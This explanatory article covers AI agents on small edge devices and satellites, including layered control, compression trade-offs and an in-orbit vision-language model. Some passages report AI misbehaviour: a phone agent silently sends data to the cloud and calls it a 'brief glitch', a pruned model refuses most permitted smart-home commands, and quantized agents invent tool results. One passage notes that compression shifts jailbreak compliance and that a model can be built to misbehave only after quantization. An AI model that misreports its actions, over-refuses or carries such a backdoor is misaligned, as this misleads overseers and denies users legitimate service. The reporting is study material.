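# AI agents running independently on many small devices, from satellites to household hardware

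## What does it mean for AI agents to run on many small devices?

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or hardware. Most agents send requests to a large model in a data centre, but engineers have also begun to place agents on or near the equipment they control, on devices such as phones, home hubs, factory gateways and satellites. These devices have little memory and power, and their connections are often poor. The subject therefore draws on machine learning and also on distributed computing and automatic control, which dealt with unreliable links and unattended machines long before language models existed.

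The idea of an agent is older than language models too. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) uses Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, to affect what it senses later. A thermostat nearly meets this definition, which is why the narrower one puts an AI model at the center. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program has to hold the agent's role, memory, plans and means of acting.

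An edge device is a computer at or near the place where sensors gather data or machines act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts phones, laptops and Internet of Things devices among them. The Internet of Things loosely refers to physical objects with a processor and a network connection, such as lamps, locks, meters and pumps. Most cheap Internet of Things devices contain a microcontroller, a complete computer on one chip, typically with less than 512 kilobytes of working memory. A language model with a billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 500 megabytes even at four bits per parameter, roughly a thousand times as much.

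Larger edge devices can hold a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) defines this as a model that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025, that included most models under 10 billion parameters, though the threshold changes as consumer hardware improves.

A fleet is all the devices that run agents for one operator or purpose. One example is a household's lights, its front-door lock, a battery that stores cheap electricity, and the small hub that connects them. The lights and the lock have microcontrollers, and the hub has room for a small language model. Another example is four satellites in low orbit that take turns photographing the same region and can reach a ground station or one another only some of the time.

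### One model in pieces, many copies, or several different models

Any of three arrangements can pass under the name of a "swarm", and they fail in different ways.

In split inference, several devices each run part of one model and pass intermediate results to each other. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to divide the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each device a set of consecutive layers. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside the layers across devices, then merges the partial results. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Petals, a system in which consumer graphics cards jointly ran a model of 176 billion parameters at about one step per second. If the four satellites each held a quarter of the layers, an image would go in at one satellite and a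 single answer would come out at another. If one satellite were out of reach, there would be no answer unless a copy of its layers existed elsewhere.

Each of the four satellites could instead carry a complete copy of the same small model. Data centres copy models to handle more requests at once, and any copy can take any request. Copies in a fleet of agents are less interchangeable because each has its own camera, memory and view of the ground, so two identical models may choose differently. If one satellite is lost, the other three still work, but the kind of image that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

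Different models can also cooperate. In the household, one model might interpret speech while another forecasts electricity use for the battery. *HearthNet* (2026) presents a smart-home system like this, in which each agent has a separate role. Several models can also work together on the same question. In *SWARM-LLM*, Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath (2026) built a gateway that sends a question of middling difficulty to several small models, groups identical answers, and weights each answer by how confident its model appears. If no answer gathers enough weight, the gateway passes the question to a large model in a data centre, which is called cloud fallback.

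### Where the deciding happens

Each of these arrangements leaves open where decisions are made. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three options for home equipment. With cloud hosting, observing, reasoning and calling tools all happen in a data centre, and the lamp and the lock receive finished commands. With local hosting, agents on hardware in the house coordinate through a message broker, a server that passes messages between devices, usually over the MQTT protocol. A hybrid system handles quick actions in the house and sends heavy reasoning to the cloud. For satellites, computers on the ground take the place of the cloud.

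Some home systems run their agent programs on local devices but are hybrids in terms of where the reasoning takes place, because their models are hosted elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues call their test house "edge-local", and its three agents run on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer. But the models they list for those agents are Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which the agents call over the internet. *HearthNet* is also a hybrid. It ran on three classes of edge hardware but depended on hosted models, which its developers hope to replace with local ones.

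The place where the model runs can also change during operation. In one test, the phone did use a local model, but Zhan and colleagues sent it 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than the model could take in. The agent software switched to a cloud provider without notifying anyone. The agent reported a "brief glitch", and only a capture of the network traffic showed where the data had gone.

### Degrees of independence

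In *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, Casasco (2026) distinguishes autonomy from AI. He uses a NASA definition of autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Under this definition, plain software can have a good deal of autonomy, while a device with a capable AI model may have almost none.

ECSS (2025), the European body for space standards, distinguishes four levels of autonomy in how a spacecraft carries out its mission. At E1, operators on the ground control it in real time. At E2, it executes a stored list of commands. At E3, it reacts to events with prepared procedures, and at E4, it re-plans its own work towards a goal. The scale fits AI agents only roughly, because it covers how a spacecraft executes operations and has no level for a device that only labels what it detects.

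| What the device may do | Household | Four satellites | Nearest ECSS level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify only | The hub labels a camera image "person at the door"; the owner works the lock | A satellite marks cloudy images; ground staff choose the next targets | E1 or E2 |
| Choose within a plan | The battery agent picks charging hours inside a window that the owner set | A satellite that detects smoke runs a prepared procedure and takes more pictures | E3 |
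| Change the plan | The battery agent abandons the week's schedule to keep a full charge before a storm | The group divides the region anew after one camera fails | E4 |

ECSS has a separate requirement for time without contact. Each mission sets the number of days that a spacecraft must be able to continue normal operations alone. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks communication. A garden timer can run unattended all summer without changing its schedule, while a battery agent may rewrite its plan every hour with the owner watching. An agent that may change its plan and goes for days without contact is far more independent than either.

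### A layered design for embedded agents

A language model is a poor fit for much of what a lock or a satellite has to do, so designers put other software beneath it. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes a reference architecture for this, with one variant for gateways that run their own small language model and another for microcontrollers that rely on a model in the cloud. Together, the two variants can be read as a stack of three layers.

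The bottom layer is deterministic control, fixed, hand-written logic that gives the same response to the same input. It checks every action for safety before the hardware carries it out, wherever the command came from. In the household, this code would block charging of an overheated battery even if an agent requested it.

The layer above the fixed logic is a small neural network that does one narrow job, such as spotting a keyword or an abnormal vibration, and fits on a microcontroller. Rüb and Gerhards estimate that these local responses take less than a millisecond. In a satellite, such a network could discard cloudy images.

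The language model is in the top layer, on the gateway or in the cloud. It interprets requests, breaks goals into steps and selects tools. By the same estimates, a reply takes 200 milliseconds to several seconds on a gateway, and a microcontroller that queries the cloud waits 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for the network. What Rüb and Gerhards call a governance layer runs alongside all three layers, keeping logs and enforcing the operator's policies across the fleet.

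This layering predates language models. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) traces the use of fast reactive layers under slower planning layers to systems that are decades older. Casasco's diagram of spacecraft control is similar, with a slow supervisory layer, a layer that computes trajectories and a bottom layer that holds the craft steady. That history gives some support to the 2026 design, but Rüb (ForestHub.ai) and Gerhards (Deloitte) offer no measurements of the whole system and leave tests of the safety check to future work.

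### Why the language model stays out of the fast loop

A control loop measures a machine, computes a correction, applies it and measures again, often hundreds of times a second. A language model is too slow for that, and it may give different answers to the same prompt. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, give the arrangement that most designers prefer a mathematical form. Let *x* be the state of the machine, say the charge and temperature of the battery, and *u* the command to it. A fast controller computes

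*u* = κ(*x*; θ)

where κ is a fixed control rule and θ stands for adjustable settings such as the target charge. The language model supplies only θ, every few seconds or minutes, and the controller keeps the old settings until new ones arrive. A call that times out therefore changes nothing.

Wrong settings are harder to deal with. Du and Chan write θ = θ\* + δ, where θ\* is the ideal setting and δ is the language model's error. If the control rule responds smoothly enough to its settings, the resulting error in the command is at most a constant *L* times the size of δ. Engineers can build controllers that stay stable under disturbances of limited size, and such a controller will also stay stable despite the language model's errors, provided those are limited too.

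Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem. The proviso matters most, because a language model comes with no guarantee about the size of its errors. The reasoning also suits the battery better than the lock, because a target charge that is five percent too high is a small disturbance, while one wrong word can switch a lock between shut and open. The lock's protection therefore has to come from a fixed rule that blocks the command.

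Some systems let a model drive a machine directly. Du and Chan cite RT-2, a model that issues a robot's actions at sub-second intervals, and note that it has essentially no formal guarantees. Their example at the opposite end is LLM4PLC, which uses a language model offline to write code for industrial controllers. Conventional tools can verify that code before anyone runs it. Engineers can prove less about a system the closer the model gets to the fast control loop. Du and Chan regard this as a limit of present theory, not a permanent barrier. For spacecraft, Casasco similarly recommends combining machine learning with existing control methods, whose stability engineers can prove, over control by AI alone.

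### What local decisions gain, and what they cost

Delay is one reason to move decisions onto the device. *Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in favour of local agents, estimates that a typical autonomous task takes 50 to 100 actions in sequence, each with a network delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds. That adds up to 10 to 50 seconds of waiting. Running the agent locally avoids this wait, but a slow hub may need several seconds to produce each reply and so lose more time than it saves. The case is stronger for satellites. Casasco lists missions with several spacecraft among those that need autonomy, because there is too little time to coordinate their observations through the ground.

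Casasco lists limited data rates among the reasons for spacecraft in orbit to make decisions on board, especially where planning on the ground would require large files such as maps. Tian and colleagues consider loss of information, rather than bandwidth, the main limit on cloud agents. In their example of a satellite with a software fault, a local agent can read the logs directly, but a remote model receives data that lost detail when software aggregated them for transmission, and the satellite may be in a different state by the time they arrive.

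For a household, the reason to run an agent locally is privacy. Video from the front door can stay in the house if the hub can interpret it. Zhan and colleagues recorded ten minutes of traffic on their home gateway, covering 280 messages, sensor readings and light commands, and found that no data left the home. Ten calls to a cloud model, by contrast, sent out 64,981 bytes. That result covers the device traffic but not the agent's reasoning, which in that house ran on hosted models.

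A lock should keep working when its internet connection fails. In Rüb and Gerhards's design, a microcontroller that loses its connection to the cloud keeps only its basic automatic safety responses, while a gateway with its own model can continue to plan. However, the gateway costs $50 to $200 or more, compared with $2 to $10 for the microcontroller, and running a three-billion-parameter model draws watts of power. They consider the cloud a better choice for a soil sensor that needs advice once an hour.

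Local decisions cost capability. Dahshan and colleagues compared three set-ups on 40 questions with known answers:

| Set-up | Correct, of 40 | Easy, of 20 | Hard, of 20 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small local model | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1.05 s |
| Large cloud model | 19 | 13 | 6 | 4.47 s |
| Cooperating small models with cloud fallback | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5.08 s |

The hybrid answered three more hard questions correctly and two fewer easy ones, and it was the slowest of the three systems, although it sent only 28 percent of prompts to the cloud. The delays are averages over 50 prompts, including ten on safety. This was a small pilot on a single desktop computer, with models that are now old and a marking scheme that rejected paraphrases, so the gap matters more than the scores themselves. Tian and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a model with 4 billion parameters that performs comparably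 to one with 671 billion on structured tool use and information-seeking, and they argue that scheduling and similar chores need no more than that. They concede that small models remain well behind in open-ended reasoning and broad knowledge, and recover less reliably from mistakes. The usefulness of small models therefore depends heavily on how often a household or satellite device encounters problems outside its routine.

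A fleet of local agents is also harder to supervise. The operator of a cloud-hosted agent can inspect and block its actions in one place, but for a local fleet somebody has to build that place. When Zhan and colleagues cut the phone's Wi-Fi, it took 35.7 seconds to become reachable by another route, and during that time nobody could command it or see what it did. A satellite can be out of reach for much longer. ECSS requires that ground control be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually, and that any function it disables stay off in normal operation until ground control restores it, but these commands still have to reach the spacecraft.

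## How is a model made small enough, and what does it lose?

Memory decides first whether a device can run a model at all. A model's parameters, also called weights, take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Most developers release models at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with four billion parameters needs 8 GB of memory. At 4 bits it needs 2 GB. A microcontroller with 512 kilobytes has room for about half a million parameters at 8 bits. For larger devices, *Cloud to Edge* (2026), a benchmark of single-board computers, lists a module with about 3 GB for its AI accelerator at $99.90 and a Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 GB at $222.75.

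The text that a model is working on takes memory too. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about four characters in English. For each token, every layer computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, and the software keeps them in a cache because all later tokens need them. The cache takes up

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The heads are parallel parts of a layer, each with its own keys and values of a given size. With 32 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 128 KiB, so 8,192 tokens take up 1 GiB. That is about half the memory needed for the weights of the four-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

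Agents fill this cache quickly because the prompt has to hold tool descriptions, sensor readings and the results of earlier steps. In Zhan and colleagues' test, 109 kilobytes of sensor data overflowed the phone. At four characters per token, that would be roughly 27,000 tokens, or more than 3 GiB of cache in the example above.

Hugging Face's *Deploying Open Source Vision Language Models (VLM) on Jetson* (2026) describes how to install a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, on Nvidia's Jetson boards. The model can work with 8,192 tokens at a time on the larger boards, but only 256 on the small Orin Nano Super. A reader who tried a board with 8 GB of memory commented that images needed at least 1,024 tokens, and that even after shutting down the desktop there was no memory left for other robotics software. The formula gives 2 GB for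 the weights at 8 bits, but the weights alone occupy about 5 GB, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision, so the formula's result is best treated as a minimum.

### Speed and energy

To produce one token, a processor normally has to use all the weights. They are too large for the fast memory on the chip, so the processor fetches them from main memory every time, and this sets a ceiling on speed:

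tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A 2 GB model whose weights are all read for each token can generate at most 100 tokens a second if the memory delivers 200 GB per second, and 5 if it delivers 10. The processor also has to read the cache, and once that has grown to 1 GiB, the limits fall to about 65 and 3 tokens a second. Data centres reduce the problem by reading the weights once for many users' requests, but a household hub usually has one request at a time.

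Mixture-of-experts models get round part of the limit by sending each token through only a few of their many parallel blocks, called experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so at 4 bits it takes up 17.5 GB but reads only about 1.5 GB of weights for each token. Such a model suits a device with plenty of slow memory, but few cheap devices have that much.

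In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) measured speed and energy use on a Raspberry Pi 5. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored at about 4 bits per parameter, produced 8 tokens a second on the board's own processor and 22 on a plug-in accelerator. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) recorded only 6.9 tokens a second with the same accelerator and names memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck. Liao and colleagues point out that results for this accelerator depend heavily on the software around it, so its rated speed of 40 trillion operations a second is a poor guide to how fast an agent will run.

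An average text answer of about 115 tokens took 135 joules and 15 seconds on the Pi's processor, and 40 joules and 6.6 seconds on the accelerator. A 50 watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules, enough for about 1,300 answers on the processor. But the board with its accelerator drew 4 watts when idle, which would empty the battery in about 12 hours even if the model answered no questions. Larger models use far more energy per answer. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports 943 joules for a 256-token answer from a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, so the same battery would last for at most about 190 answers.

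The energy of a request has a fixed part and a part that grows with the answer. For a question about a medium-sized image, Liao and colleagues fitted

Pi with accelerator: energy = 10.3 J + 0.386 J × output tokens

Jetson Orin Nano: energy = 2.8 J + 0.563 J × output tokens

The Jetson is the better choice for a hub whose outputs are shorter than 42 tokens, such as "person at the door", and the Pi is better for one that writes longer descriptions. Without the accelerator, the Pi reached its temperature limit after about 15 minutes of continuous work and lost 24 percent of its speed.

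Satellites have the opposite problem, because their images are huge and their answers are short. In *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge*, Janveja, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ground tests of a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on a Jetson board of a kind that satellites carry. An image of 2 by 2 kilometres enters the model as about 400 tiles of 576 tokens each, and answering one question about it took five to seven minutes. Some satellites take about 10,000 images a day, and answering one question about each would take the board more than a month.

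The Rift system first discards tiles that do not resemble the target object, then spends fewer tokens on those that probably do not contain it. This cut energy use by 78 percent and raised accuracy from 45 to 73 percent. Discarding tiles of open water can improve accuracy because it gives the model fewer chances to report a ship that is not there. In a scene of 400 tiles, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about four false alarms.

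### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Four bits allow sixteen values. In the simplest common method, the software splits the weights into groups of 64 and chooses the sixteen values separately for each group.

Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values have 15 gaps between them, so

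step = (0.45 + 0.30) ÷ 15 = 0.05

A weight of 0.12 lies 0.42 above the minimum of −0.30, which is 8.4 steps of 0.05. The software rounds this to 8 and stores it. When the model runs, the device restores the weight as −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10, a change of 0.02. No weight in the group can change by more than half a step, or 0.025.

Each group also stores its minimum and its step, at 16 bits apiece, which adds half a bit per weight. The four-billion-parameter model therefore needs 2.25 GB in practice. Larger groups would reduce this overhead, but a single extreme weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight here were 3.0, the step would grow to 0.22, and the other 63 weights could be off by as much as 0.11.

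Some methods round more carefully. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to find which rounding errors would change the model's output most, and reduce those. The Q4_K_M format in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, keeps some parts of the model at higher precision and averages about 5 bits per weight.

Errors grow quickly below 4 bits. In the example group, the step is 0.05 at 4 bits, 0.11 at 3 bits and 0.25 at 2 bits. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, gave three models 67 tasks that required calls to weather tools, with prompts in Polish. The strongest, with 11 billion parameters, solved 54 tasks at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. The other two also collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, but the models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model mostly made up an answer without calling a tool,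 while a 7-billion-parameter model went on for several steps and thousands of tokens before it failed. On a satellite, a made-up answer would produce a false report, and a long failed run would drain the battery. One independent researcher ran the experiment on a small set of tasks, but the drop is too large to be chance.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting parts of it. The software runs the model on sample text, scores how much each part contributes, removes the lowest-scoring parts, and retrains the rest. One common score compares a layer's input with its output, on the assumption that a layer that barely changes its input can be removed. Developers can also remove channels and attention heads within layers, or experts from a mixture-of-experts model.

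In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and retrained them on a million tokens. The percentages are shares of the original score.

| Model | Layers removed | Function calling: after removal | Function calling: after retraining | Maths: after removal | Maths: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
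| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 21% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 93% | 6% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 97% | 2% | 21% |

Function calling means naming the right tool with the right arguments, so an agent that loses this ability can't use its tools. Removing two of sixteen layers saves at most an eighth of the memory, while storing each weight in 4.5 bits instead of 16 saves 72 percent and does far less harm. Retraining restored most of the function calling ability in three of the four models, but the retraining data closely resembled the tests, and Dhoka and colleagues warn that the recovery may be smaller on other tasks. Maths scores recovered slowly and were still at 29 to 58 percent of their original level after 4.48 million tokens of retraining.

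Larger models with a narrower job hold up better. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa division, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned models with 4 to 35 billion parameters and retrained them on smart-home commands. At 10 percent pruning, seven of the eight combinations of ordinary model and pruning method lost less than 0.6 points of accuracy. With heavier pruning, accuracy fell sharply. The models began to get the details of an action wrong before they got its type wrong, so a heavily pruned model might still produce a valid "set brightness" command but send it to the wrong lamp.

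Heavy pruning also made one model refuse most commands that it could have carried out. The original Qwen3-4B refused 7.7 percent of these commands, but after 50 percent pruning by one method, it refused 80.8 percent. The pruned model correctly declined 99.9 percent of impossible commands, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of those.

Zhang and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model withstood pruning much better. They removed 70 percent of its experts, cutting it from 35 billion to about 12.5 billion parameters, and found no significant loss. Each token still passed through as many experts as before, and most of the others were probably never necessary for smart-home commands. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the pruned model would take up about 7 GB, still a tight fit for a board with 8 GB.

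### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Dhoka and colleagues retrained their pruned models this way, using the unpruned model as the teacher and only the answers that passed an automatic check.

A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose that after "The front door is" the teacher gives 70 percent to "locked", 25 percent to "closed" and 5 percent to "open". A line of ordinary text contains only one of these words, and training on it pushes the probabilities of the other two down. In distillation, the student instead minimises

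loss = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student also learns that "closed" was a reasonable choice and "open" a poor one. Each line of text therefore carries more information.

The student also picks up the teacher's faults. In the experiment by Dhoka and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 51 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the pruned copy trained on its answers refused 59 percent.

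Developers often combine the methods. Prejzner's 7-billion-parameter model is a pruned and distilled version of the 11-billion-parameter one. At 3 bits, the smaller model solved 31 of the 67 tasks and the larger model solved 48. In six of the tasks, the model had to use the first city in a list that was not in order of distance. At 8 bits, the larger model solved all six and the smaller model solved none. An agent that replaces its tool's output with a plausible answer is a poor choice for an unmonitored device.

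### Small losses over many steps

Quantizing a model to 4 bits lowers its scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly, but small errors matter more when the model runs as an agent. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on tool use and workflow generation but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

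The risk of failure accumulates over steps, which may explain part of that difference. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

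A drop in a model's success rate from 99 to 97 percent per step would hardly show in a test of single calls, but it lowers the success rate on a 20-step task from 82 to 54 percent. Tian and colleagues put a typical autonomous task at 50 to 100 actions, where even 99 percent per step is not good enough.

The formula is too pessimistic for many real agents. Failures tend to cluster: if they all fell on the same 5 percent of tasks, the other 95 percent would succeed however long they were. Agents can also notice a failure and try again. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time, notices four out of five failures and gets one retry has an effective rate of

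0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%

per step, which gives 79 percent over 20 steps instead of 36.

An agent's ability to recover from errors can hide the damage from quantization. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits on a benchmark in which the agent solves customers' problems through conversation and tool calls. On the telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7 percent at 16 bits and 65.4 percent at 4 bits, a difference within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The benchmark allows up to ten failed calls per task, and the agent usually recovered before it reached that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted only the tasks that succeeded with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit agent scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit agent.

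Nearly all the bad calls at 4 bits named tools that the model already tended to invent at 16 bits, so an operator could have predicted the problem. Qwen-3.6 models rarely invented tools at 16 bits, and quantization did not make them do so significantly more often. A prompt that told the agent to diagnose each failed call and try again removed the damage in Gemma. That works in customer support, where a call to a missing tool only returns an error message. It would not catch a valid command that unlocks the wrong door, because that command returns no error.

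*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that coding agents at 4 bits can keep their final accuracy but use tools and fail differently. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compares how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recover when a tool temporarily stops working. For one Qwen model, the 8-bit version ranged from 50 points worse to 35 points better, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some of that spread is surely noise, since there were only twenty tasks, but it still suggests that developers can't learn much about other prompts by testing one.

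### Refusals after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test this on the full-precision model. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six older models with up to seven billion parameters. In ten versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Seven of the ten were made with AWQ or GPTQ. In the six Q4_K_M versions, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points, although Kadadekar rejected one of them after further safety checks.

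Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that reducing a model from 16 bits to 4 can make it either more or less likely to produce harmful content. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round refusals, at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0 percent of the time at 16 bits and 24.2 percent at 4 bits.

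To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, the same size as the rounding errors. These moved refusals up or down by a few points, but the average shift was near zero. When Kaya reversed the real rounding errors, the shift also reversed, and it grew when they were enlarged. So the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding, and the number of bits does not predict it. Q4_K_M left both models unchanged in this study as well.

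The two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions refused over 20 points less often, while Kaya's default 4-bit version complied less often. The studies used different prompts and conversion software, and if the exact rounding matters as much as Kaya argues, such conflicts are unsurprising. An attacker can even build a model that misbehaves only after quantization.

Pruning reduces refusals of unsafe prompts more consistently. Dhoka and colleagues found that their four original models refused 66 to 97 percent of these prompts, while the pruned versions refused 29 to 51 percent before retraining. With any of these methods, a fleet operator has to test the exact file that goes onto the devices.

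### Narrow tasks and better small models

Most of this evidence concerns general abilities, but an agent in a household or on a satellite needs only a few of them. A smart-home agent chooses from a short list of operations and devices, which is probably why the models in the Alexa study lost so little under mild pruning after training on such commands.

Software can also take over tasks that small models do badly. Prejzner asked models to compute an average temperature. Given only the numbers, the 11-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1 of 10 cases and the 7-billion-parameter model in none. When the prompt set out four tool calls that led to the same result, they succeeded in 9 and 7 of 10, counting answers with the right number in the wrong format. The comparison is exploratory. The prompt for the numbers-only version did not say that tools were forbidden, but scores stayed low when Prejzner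 reran it with the rule stated. Each extra tool call also adds a step that can go wrong.

Small models are also improving quickly. Current families with models under ten billion parameters include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's Ministral and Meta's Muse Glimmer. On Jang and colleagues' telecom tasks, Qwen-3.5-9B scored 91.6 percent at 16 bits and 95.2 percent at 4 bits, a difference within the noise. Gemma-4-31B, more than three times its size, scored 66.7 percent. The older models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned, with under two billion parameters, got only 54 to 86 percent of single function calls right even before pruning. Choosing a better small model can therefore matter more than choosing how to compress it, although a strong score in telecom support does not prove that a model can manage a battery or plan a satellite's observations.

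Hardware still limits a compressed model. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 5 GB, so it fits on a hub with 8 GB of memory. If that memory delivers 10 GB per second, the model can produce at most two tokens a second, and a tool call of 50 tokens takes at least 25 seconds.

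## Where do such agents already run, and what do they decide alone?

Small vision-language models now run in orbit, on the same family of Nvidia boards that researchers use on the ground. So far they interpret images and answer questions about them. Operators have given other kinds of AI, such as planning software and narrow neural networks, more control of spacecraft.

### A vision-language model on YAM-9

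Loft Orbital flies instruments and software for other organisations on its own satellites. One of them, YAM-9, reached orbit on 28 November 2025, according to the company's *YAM-9* (2025). On 16 April 2026, its onboard Jetson AGX Orin computer ran NAVI-Orbital, a program that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed with Loft. In the preprint *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues write that this was, to their knowledge, the first demonstration in orbit of a vision-language model working entirely on board.

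The model is Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, which the team did not retrain for the satellite's camera. *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that engineers had to trim the surrounding software so that it needed fewer libraries and less memory.

An orchestrator agent runs the steps, a detector agent classifies and summarises each image, and a dialog agent answers the operator's questions about the results. A state machine connects them, so the developers fixed in advance which step can follow which. All three run on one satellite and would stop together if its computer failed.

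NAVI-Orbital mainly makes it easier for operators to give the satellite a new task. Teaching a satellite to recognise a new feature usually means writing command sequences, retesting the onboard software and sending up new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, the operator edits a prompt and uploads it. Fernholz reports that researchers asked for places where the natural environment meets human development, and for infrastructure around railway hubs. Skipping the retesting also removes a safeguard. A new prompt probably needs some testing too, given how much Hu's results depended on the wording.

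### What two pictures can show

On the ground, the system correctly classified 88.16 percent of 7,960 images from AID, a benchmark of aerial scenes such as beaches, mountains and residential areas, with a statistical margin of less than one percentage point. But those images were curated, while on YAM-9 the model received uncorrected images from the satellite's own camera. ScienceAlert reported that the system had made only two live captures in orbit, with more planned.

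Suppose the model described both correctly. A model that is right 88 percent of the time would do that in 77 percent of cases, and one that is right half the time would do it in 25 percent, so two successes hardly tell them apart. After *n* successes and no failures, the lowest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

lower limit = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Two correct answers out of two captures would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model is right at least 22 percent of the time in orbit. Raising that minimum to 88 percent would take 24 correct answers in a row, and measuring the model's accuracy to within five points would take about 160 captures.

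Two captures are enough to show that the whole chain works, from taking new pictures with the camera to running the model on them on the board's graphics processor and producing text. Delfa Victoria and colleagues call this a "feasibility result". They did not test prompts designed to mislead the model, and their preprint had not yet been peer reviewed when ScienceAlert covered it.

Sending a description instead of an image could save a very large amount of data. An uncompressed 45-megapixel colour image takes up about 135 MB, while a 500-character description takes up 500 bytes. However, ground staff can't check the description without the image, so they would need both, at least for the cases that matter.

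Loft also wants satellites to watch an area continuously and report only when something meets the operator's criteria. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images a day show an oil spill, and that the model catches 88 percent of spills and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other images. It would send about nine real reports and 100 false ones each day. Staff could dismiss the false ones by looking at the images, but they would get no report of the spill the model missed.

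Some of Loft's examples are also harder than classifying a scene. To flag new construction near a border, the satellite has to compare images from different dates. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes object detection in single images as maturing, but complex analysis over time as largely unaddressed on board. Another example, from Loft's head of AI, is a satellite that reports anything "suspicious" at a border. The operator would let the model decide what counts as suspicious, and an accuracy score for classifying beaches and mountains is little evidence of how well it would do that.

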